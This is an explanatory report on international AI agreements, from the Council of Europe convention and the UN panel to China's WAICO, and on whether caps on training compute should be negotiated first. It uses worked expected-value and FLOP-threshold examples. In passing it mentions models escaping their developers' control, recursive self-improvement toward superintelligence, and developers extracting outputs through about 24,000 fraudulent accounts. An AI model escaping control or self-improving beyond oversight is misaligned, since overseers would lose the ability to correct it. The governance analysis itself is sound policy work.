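# Choosing which international AI agreements to pursue first, and whether limits on computing power should lead

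## The kinds of international AI agreement and where diplomacy stands

International agreements on artificial intelligence are arrangements through which states coordinate how they develop, use or supervise AI. These arrangements, called *instruments*, include treaties, joint declarations, emergency contact lines, common technical standards and permanent organisations. Most existing AI instruments date from 2023 or later. By December 2026 states had produced one human rights treaty that was still not in force, one new intergovernmental organisation, a scientific panel at the United Nations and several voluntary declarations. None of them limits how capable an AI system a company or government may build. Some researchers want an agreement that does, and their best-known proposals would limit compute, the computing power that AI models need.

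### How instruments differ

The most familiar difference between agreements is legal force. A government signs a treaty to signal support, then ratifies it, usually after its parliament has agreed, and so accepts it as law. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The AI example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, contrasts the convention, which imposes legal obligations on states that ratify it, with the earlier "soft law", which imposed none. The voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023 is soft law. Binding obligations can still be vague, and a voluntary code can make quite precise recommendations.

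Agreements also differ in how many states take part. The Kensington Treaty on friendship and cooperation has only two parties, Britain and Germany. It came into force on 8 October 2026 and covers AI alongside defence, quantum technology and space, according to Report.az's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026). China's World AI Cooperation Organization, by contrast, has 38 founding members. A two-party agreement needs only two governments' consent, but it doesn't bind any other state.

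Some agreements restrict or direct behaviour, while others only provide for exchanging information. A ban on training AI models above a certain size would be a restriction, but no such ban exists. The Council of Europe convention has a milder rule about behaviour, which requires parties to seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. An example of information exchange is the "incident line" for AI emergencies that came out of the 2026 talks between the United States and China, as The Brussels Times reported. A restriction gives each party a reason to cheat and to worry that others are cheating. Verification, meaning how parties check that the others keep the agreement, is therefore a much bigger problem for restrictions than for a contact line.

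Finally, states can write rules or build institutions. A rule sets out from the start what parties must do, while an institution, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, is a standing body that may later produce findings, standards or further rules. Each of these four distinctions can be applied separately to the same agreement. A treaty between two states that capped the size of AI training runs and set up a joint inspectorate to check compliance would be binding, bilateral, restrictive and institutional.

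### Compute, training runs and the chip supply

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The parameters start out more or less random. In a *training run*, computers feed the model data, mostly text split into short fragments called *tokens*. At each step, the model predicts the next token, and the computers measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. A run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

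*Compute* is the amount of arithmetic all this takes. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the corrections. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Its training run needs roughly $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}$, or $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A single AI chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 475 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish in under three weeks.

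That is why frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are trained in large data centres rather than university labs, and why their cost rises so fast. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Doubling both quadruples the compute. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Growth slowed after 2020. Models also need compute every time someone uses them, which a limit on training alone would not restrict.

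Compute appeals to negotiators because chips are easier to track and control than algorithms, data or researchers. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, and researchers can change employers. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and the buildings that house them draw a great deal of power. Their supply chain is also narrow. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over one of these firms has influence over who can train a frontier model. The United States has begun to organise supplier countries into a coalition called Pax Silica.

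The finished computers are also concentrated. The UN's scientific panel cited estimates that the United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. If those estimates are about right, an agreement between the US and Chinese governments could cover nine-tenths of that capacity, and a treaty without the United States would miss three-quarters of it even with a hundred members.

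Proposals that build on these facts are for *compute-focused agreements*, whose main rule concerns chips, data centres, or the amount or use of computation. Many rely on a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation above which a training run would have to be reported, licensed or halted. No existing multilateral instrument contains such a rule.

### The summits and the G7 process

The present round of AI diplomacy began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, 16 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris, the United States and Britain, which had hosted the first summit,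 declined to sign the final statement. The meetings' name changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" to "AI Impact Summit" as their agendas moved away from catastrophic risk and towards investment and access.

The summit declarations are not legally binding, and a state that ignores one faces no formal procedure. The summits did produce shared information. The Bletchley participants commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel.

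The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began its own talks on AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process, at its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima. Five months later, the talks produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary for companies and places no duty on the governments that wrote it. China, which is not a G7 member, had no part in drafting it.

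### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law took about two years to negotiate and is usually described as the first binding international treaty on AI.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had 21 signatories in late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. They include Britain, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and the United States, but not China, Russia or India. The Council of Europe says that all G7 members have signed, which is true only if the European Union's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. Only the European Union has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

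Under the treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It has one, from the European Union, which is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the 15 members that have signed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four governments ratified in the second week of December 2026, it could not bind anyone before April 2027.

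Some of the delay is procedural. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, points to the parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new domestic rules that ratification can require. It also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can claim credit for supporting rights-based AI rules without yet changing its own law. Signing does have some legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. But it's hard to think of an AI project that would breach this obligation.

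If the convention enters into force, each party would need laws or other measures that keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would also need remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, a framework for assessing and reducing risks, and an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. It would report to a Conference of the Parties within two years and periodically after that. Parties have more discretion over private companies. Each must "address risks and impacts" from them, but may choose between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act.

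The exemptions matter more for anyone worried about frontier models. National defence is outside the convention's scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a model counts as development, so a company could train the most powerful model yet and remain mostly outside the treaty until release. Each party must assess for itself whether certain *uses* of AI call for a moratorium or ban. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, with no court or sanctions, and any party can leave on a few months' notice.

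These shortcomings don't prevent the convention from doing what its drafters intended, which was to protect rights. The drafters also left room for supplementary instruments on specific issues. A rule on computing power could in principle be one of them, although China would not take part in the negotiations.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN has two AI bodies with nearly universal reach but no power to make rules. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, and the idea for the panel came from an earlier UN advisory body, according to Secretary-General António Guterres in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full assessment for 2027. The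 second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting. Its first session was scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with companies, academics and civil society groups invited alongside governments, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

Neither body obliges states to do anything. The panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* noted, and the Dialogue is a place to talk. Their value, if any, lies in giving governments a common set of facts to argue from. According to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, the panel's members warned in its first findings that by the time there is enough evidence to understand what advanced systems will do, it may be too late to put safeguards in place.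 This matters for the order in which states seek agreements, because starting with years of shared study would use up time in which limits might still work.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. States signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the official notice, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), though the Brussels Times gave the founding date as 29 July. There were 29 signatories on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu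 Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, and The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* gives this as the reason many in the West dismiss the organisation as theatre. But the two camps overlap, since Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention.

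WAICO's legal status is somewhat unclear. China was the first state to ratify the agreement establishing it, but on 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the organisation as still being set up, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the day the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree.

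The published descriptions of WAICO's obligations are all about cooperation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru adds joint research and education projects and the alignment of national strategies. Nothing in these lists would restrict what a member trains or builds. The Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official, speaking at what it describes as the first WAICO summit, called for fair and affordable access to computing power for all countries. That is one delegation's speech, but it fits China's emphasis on helping poorer states build AI capacity. Many members want more compute,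 and a proposal to cap it would have to address that.

### What should come first

The UN panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, draws on 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies and finds that very different forums have arrived at similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers and cooperation on security. On this view, states can worry less about choosing among frameworks and pursue practical cooperation in many forums at once, without waiting for a comprehensive deal between the United States and China.

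The convergence may well be real, but it covers the easier matters. The shared priorities do not include limits on training frontier models, and two countries hold most of the relevant computers. Turbov also observes that the institutions states build early become the baseline for later proposals, and that options available while those institutions are being built can close afterwards, which is a reason to choose the order deliberately.

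International AI agreements are slow to build. The Council of Europe convention took two years to negotiate, and two years after it opened for signature only one party had ratified it, even though it requires rather little of AI developers. A limit on compute would require far more, and the governments involved trust each other less. Every proposal also draws on the same foreign ministries, the same small pool of technical experts and the same few hours of leaders' time, and a concession that a government makes for one agreement may not be available for the next. Negotiators therefore cannot pursue everything at once, and have to decide which agreement to seek first and whether it should be one that limits compute.

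## What makes one agreement a better priority than another

An agreement should come first if extra work on it would do more good than the same work on any other agreement. Priority therefore differs from importance, which is how much good an agreement would do if states signed and kept it, and from feasibility, which is how likely they are to sign it. A very important treaty can be a poor use of next year's diplomacy if nobody can get it signed, and so can a very feasible one if governments would sign it without any further push.

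80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing what to work on, uses the same test. The good that extra money or labour does depends on the scale of the problem, how much of it a doubling of effort would solve, and how much effort already goes into it. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on preventing it, but many scientists think it very hard to prevent, which counts heavily against working on it now. A sceptic would say that a cap on computing power is also important and neglected but very hard to achieve.

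Research on AI agreements has mostly used other tests. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposals for AI arms control tend to pick out capabilities that all parties would want to limit and could limit in practice, with some means of checking. Those two criteria help identify which agreements are possible, but they don't help much in choosing among possible agreements that compete for the same negotiators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that earlier treaties show states can adopt similar mechanisms, but not that those mechanisms would work for AI. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten find no structured way to judge whether the proposed agreements are enforceable, or which combination of policies would work best.

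### What the estimate has to include

The largest number in the estimate is usually the harm that an agreement would prevent if its parties kept it. That number should include only harm the agreement could prevent. A hotline might stop two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

The value of effort depends on how much it raises the chance of agreement. For limits on compute, the starting chance is low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and dependent on technical mechanisms that aren't yet good enough for governments to rely on. But a low starting chance doesn't determine whether the effort is worthwhile, because a year's work could double a 2 per cent chance or leave it unchanged. The increase also depends on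 who does the work, since an American president can influence the odds of a compute cap far more than a small research group can.

80,000 Hours expects each additional unit of effort on a problem to achieve less than the last, since people take the best opportunities first. Treaties can be an exception. The fifth ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention can achieve more than the second, third or fourth, because the convention needs at least five to enter into force.

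States may also sign and then not comply, or comply to no effect. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Most others, including security treaties, did not, and the results cast particular doubt on treaties without enforcement mechanisms. This is a reason to start from a low estimate of the chance that a compute cap would work, since it would be a security agreement between states that no higher authority can punish. But the results don't measure compliance directly, because a treaty can fail when its parties ignore it or when they obey it but its obligations are too weak to matter.

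Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a compute cap whose parties cannot shut down each other's data centres. States would then comply mainly because a breach would damage their reputations. Finke also points out that AI would keep improving under the cap as algorithms and training data got better, so the cap's protection would weaken with time. Parties could also leave, and Finke recommends allowing this in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. An estimate of such a treaty's effect over ten years has to allow for the chance that it ends much sooner.

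Agreements can also have harmful side effects. A cap that delays dangerous AI would probably also delay some useful AI, and with it new medicines and some of the economic growth governments hope for. A notification channel requires little more than staff time, but it could expose information that a government or company wants to keep private.

### A worked comparison

For two agreements that would take the same amount of work, the gain from working on each is roughly

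$$G = \Delta p \times V \times c$$

where $\Delta p$ is the rise in the probability of the agreement that the work brings about, $V$ is the agreement's value if the parties keep it, and $c$ is compliance, from 0 (nobody keeps it) to 1 (everybody does). $V$ covers the harm prevented over the whole time the agreement stays effective, minus side costs, and compares the result with having no agreement. Multiplying by a probability treats a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a certain 10 per cent reduction in it. 80,000 Hours uses the same convention and calls it an approximation, since someone who dislikes risk would value the two differently.

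Take a compute cap and a notification channel through which states tell each other about serious AI incidents. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a year's work would raise the chance of the cap from 2 to 4 per cent, that the cap is worth 100 if kept, and that compliance would be 0.6. The same work would raise the chance of the channel from 40 to 60 per cent, the channel is worth 5, and compliance would be 0.8. Then

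$$G_{\text{cap}} = 0.02 \times 100 \times 0.6 = 1.2$$

$$G_{\text{channel}} = 0.20 \times 5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$$

A year's work on the cap does 50% more good than the same work on the channel, even though the cap would still fail 96 times in 100. The cap has priority only because the work adds more to its expected value, raising it from 1.2 to 2.4, while work on the channel raises that agreement's value from 1.6 to 2.4. Total expected value would be a poor guide here, since the channel's is higher before the work and the two are equal afterwards.

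Its lead doesn't survive much change in the inputs. In the table, each row changes one number and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Value in the example | The channel overtakes the cap if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cap's chance | 2 points | below 1.3 points |
| Cap's value if kept | 100 | below 67 |
| Compliance with the cap | 0.6 | below 0.4 |
| Rise in the channel's chance | 20 points | above 30 points |
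| Channel's value if kept | 5 | above 7.5 |
| Compliance with the channel | 0.8 | never (full compliance gives a gain of only 1.0) |

In the first row, if the work lifted the cap's chance to 3 per cent instead of 4, the gain would be 0.6 and the channel would come first. Nobody can tell a 3 per cent chance of a treaty from a 4 per cent chance, so a calculation like this can't settle whether a cap should lead. It can show where people disagree. Two people might agree on how dangerous AI is and how well states would comply, but reach opposite conclusions because their estimates of the treaty's chance differ by one percentage point.

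Duration, drawbacks and effort can also reverse the order. Suppose the value of 100 stands for five years of protection worth 20 a year. If better algorithms make the cap useless after three years, its value falls to 60, its gain falls to 0.72, and the channel leads. Drawbacks worth 40 would have the same effect. If the cap takes more than one and a half times as much work as the channel, it does less good per unit of work.

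The formula also treats a broken agreement as merely worthless, when it might be worse than that. One side could obey the cap while the other secretly trained larger models. To allow for this, read $c$ as the chance that the parties keep the agreement, and let $L$ be the loss if they don't:

$$G = \Delta p \times [cV - (1 - c)L]$$

If $L$ is 50, the cap's gain drops to $0.02 \times (60 - 20) = 0.8$, the same as the channel's. If $L$ is above 150, the gain is negative, so working for the cap does harm.

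80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem, such as malaria, tends to look more pressing than a broad one, such as global health, because the narrow definition picks out the most promising part. For the same reason, one well-designed notification channel will look better than "compute agreements" as a class, which includes weak proposals as well as strong ones. The formula also treats the two agreements as independent, although work on one could make the other more or less likely.

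### The world without an agreement

Every value in the example is a difference from what would happen with no agreement, and this baseline is hard to establish even for treaties that are decades old. Helm and Sprinz (1999) proposed judging environmental agreements against two imagined cases, one with no agreement and one with a perfect agreement. Sulphur dioxide emissions in Eastern Europe fell a good deal in the decade after the Helsinki sulphur protocol of 1985, but the region's economies collapsed in the same period, which might account for nearly all of the fall. Helm and Sprinz therefore asked experienced policy experts what would have happened without the agreements, and averaged the answers. They found that two European air pollution treaties had helped, though by much less than a perfect treaty would have. They also warn against taking high compliance as a sign of success, because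 states find it easy to meet modest targets. The notification channel's invented compliance of 0.8 could be high for this reason.

Experts disagree about the baseline for AI. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the world is safer if the United States stays ahead and accepts no binding limits. In their view, American AI already strengthens cyber defence and the armed forces, and liberal democracies would be worse off if China decided how AI develops. They argue that a treaty would hold back the United States but not its rivals, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. Catching them, they say, would require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which competitors are very unlikely to grant. They think nuclear agreements were easier to monitor because the goal was clear and the components were scarce. They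 conclude that rivals would use American restraint to catch up or even pull ahead.

In the formula, this objection amounts to a very low $c$ and a very high $L$ for a compute cap. It hardly applies to a notification channel. McBride and Thierer call dialogue between countries on AI safety "wise", but they oppose a formal constraint on what American companies may build.

Later evidence has weakened part of McBride and Thierer's case. In January 2025 they wrote that AI was unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. By August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, could point to models that design working viral genomes and clearly outperform human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. Having no agreement is therefore more dangerous than McBride and Thierer supposed, whichever country leads.

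Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a lead in AI would not bring lasting safety. They see no finish line unless one country permanently disables the other. Advances also spread to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Chinese developers have also trained their systems on the outputs of American ones, in one case through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Arbel and Tokson are right, faster American progress speeds up Chinese progress too. Each country also takes the other's investment as a threat, and developers under pressure to hurry spend less time on testing. Arbel and Tokson argue that governments could again consider common safety standards,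 pacing and agreements on military AI if they stopped treating AI as a race.

The point about leaks is persuasive for algorithms but weaker for hardware. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades. They also accept that self-improving AI might make a lead durable, but doubt that the returns would grow fast enough. That doubt matters a great deal because, according to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and automated research could achieve far more in that time than today's research does. Even then, the lead would make AI safer only if the leading country used some of it to work on safety, and a country that thinks it is in a race has little reason to do that.

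Arbel and Tokson's reply also answers only half of the original argument. They show that the baseline is probably worse than McBride and Thierer think, which raises $V$, but not that a rival would keep a treaty, so $c$ and $L$ don't change. Someone could accept everything Arbel and Tokson say about racing and still think a compute cap is a bad priority because China, or the United States, would cheat.

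Knight (2025), a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, takes a position between these two in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*. Knight agrees that the United States should lead, but argues that to do so it needs its allies, a bigger part in writing international standards, and the network of national AI safety institutes that work together on assessing models. If Knight is right, there would still be a fair amount of cooperation without a compute treaty, so a cap should get credit only for what it would add.

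### How people set priorities in practice

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The Institute for Progress answered the following month with five criteria for choosing what to do now. A measure should:

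1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks turn out to be unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid setting up a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

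The Institute for Progress found 23 measures in seven areas that meet all five criteria. Most are domestic, such as a larger budget for the government's AI testing centre, and a few prepare for international talks and for checking compliance with later agreements. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same work, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. Because of that uncertainty, the third criterion is meant to pick out steps that nobody will regret if the danger proves small.

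The criteria screen out measures but don't rank those that pass. They can also rule out the agreement with the larger expected gain. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the cap's value of 100 is an average: 220 if the risks prove serious and −20 if they don't, with even odds. The channel is worth 5 either way. The cap has the larger expected gain but fails the third criterion, because it does net harm if the risks prove small. A government that is unsure about the risks and afraid of causing damage may sensibly prefer the channel. If it waits on the cap and the risks prove serious, however, it could regret that much more than it would have regretted an unnecessary cap. The Institute for Progress designed its criteria for preparatory steps, and a cap that fails them today could still be right later.

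Other researchers have surveyed panels of experts using the *Delphi method*, in which panel members answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and the experts estimated harm only for those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. They did this for both business as usual and a scenario of "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

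The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. They rated dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent. They put competitive dynamics, meaning races between AI developers or states, at 16.6 per cent. With pragmatic efforts, their estimates fell to about 12 per cent for each of the first two risks and about 7 per cent for competitive dynamics.

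Saeri and colleagues rank risks, not agreements, so the large fall they report for racing doesn't show that racing responds well to policy or that a treaty against it should come first. They kept their description of the pragmatic efforts deliberately brief, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind, and nobody rated a compute cap or a hotline. A large fall may only mean that a risk started high and had further to drop. Saeri and colleagues also list as a limitation that they didn't ask which mitigations work or how tractable each risk is. Their results help estimate the harm at stake, which is one part of $V$, but not $\Delta p$ or $c$.

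Even as a ranking of risks, the results are less firm than the percentages suggest. The five most severe risks nearly tied, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Experts who answer surveys about AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do, and 79 per cent of this panel came from Europe or North America.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues did ask about international agreements in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), but they surveyed a much smaller group. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy to a two-round *policy Delphi*, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreement rather than produce consensus. Twenty-two people answered the first round, in spring 2024, and 19 answered the second, for a total of 29 different people. Most worked at universities, think tanks or EU institutions, and hardly any worked in industry. In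 the first round, participants rated statements about the future for both probability and desirability.

In the first round, 86 per cent of respondents called it desirable for treaties or international bodies to provide robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, and 28 per cent called it likely. Almost half thought it desirable for safety concerns to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, but 82 per cent rated this unlikely or gave a neutral answer. Even so, 58 per cent agreed in the second round that the EU should proactively regulate the chips, computing power and infrastructure behind AI.

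The 28 per cent is a share of about 22 people, so it shouldn't go into the formula as a 28 per cent chance. A treaty that is desirable but unlikely isn't necessarily a bad priority. It may be the best one to work on if effort can make it more likely, and close to the worst if effort can't. Ojanen and colleagues asked how likely the outcomes were, but not how much a determined effort would raise their chances. The answers are also more than two years old. Since then states have set up the UN's scientific panel and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, though neither yet amounts to robust governance.

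Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable the possible mitigations are. For international agreements, a panel would need to estimate how much a year of serious diplomacy would raise the chance of reaching each one, and whether the parties would then comply with it.

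## What compute-focused agreements would limit, and whether that would restrain AI

A cap on compute prevents harm only if less computing power means less dangerous AI. How far that holds depends partly on what the agreement limits. Some proposals would cap the size of a single training run, while others would cap the growth of data centres or the share of its compute that a company may use to build better models. These proposals would restrain the states that sign them, whereas agreements among allies to control chips mostly restrain rivals by keeping advanced hardware from them.

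### Caps on training runs

The strictest detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to prevent *superintelligence*, which they define as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their rules depend on the size of the training run:

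- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer needs permission first. It must hand over its code, open its training data to inspection and estimate the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.

A separate limit bars anyone from using more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to further train a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect. Anyone can download many of today's large models, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might stop people from improving them much.

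These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. The treaty would therefore limit new training to less compute than many existing models had used, although companies could keep selling access to the models they already had.

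The thresholds are easier to picture as chips and days. The usual yardstick is the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second in a low-precision number format. Suppose that a training run keeps the chips busy half the time, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then reach the lower threshold in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 7.3 \text{ days}$$

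and the ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP in two years. If each chip sustained only $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the times would be 18 days and five years. The draft treaty accordingly lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Owners of anything larger would have to put it in a declared facility. Ten thousand H100s, a modest number for a large AI company, would pass the ban in 28 hours, so everything depends on whether inspectors could see what the big facilities are doing.

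Developers can still get more out of each operation under a limit on compute, so the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. It would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they include it only because they think the compute limit would fail without it.

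In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus on how to enforce a ceiling on compute, using a system they call a "Compute Pause Button". Some of the controls would be built into the hardware, such as chips that stop after a set number of operations or need a renewed licence to keep running. A registry would track chips and their buyers, and governments would control exports and set quotas for chip production. They are less definite about the ceiling itself, but mention $10^{25}$ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often use, which is ten times what Scher and colleagues would allow. They also acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially the changes to hardware, aren't ready for use.

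### Caps on data centres and on research

A simpler idea is to limit construction. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. He argues that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, requires enormous additional capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. Other countries could join and might get permission to build more to serve their own populations. The post gives no figure for the limit.

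Wenger's rule is appealing because large data centres are hard to hide. But if an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, one gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them. At the rate used above, those chips would pass the draft treaty's $10^{24}$ ceiling in about 24 minutes. A limit on new construction also wouldn't cover existing data centres, where owners could install newer chips that do more operations per watt. The rule would slow the growth of compute without stopping it, and both countries could still train models far larger than Scher and colleagues would permit.

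Another approach limits what companies do with their compute rather than how much they have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 66 per cent of its compute on *capabilities research*, meaning anything that helps to make models more capable. Under pacing, that share would fall to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent would go to serving customers. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering training data, training itself, and running models to support any of these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capability, because companies would otherwise relabel much of their capabilities research as safety work. The company would log every job, publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it.

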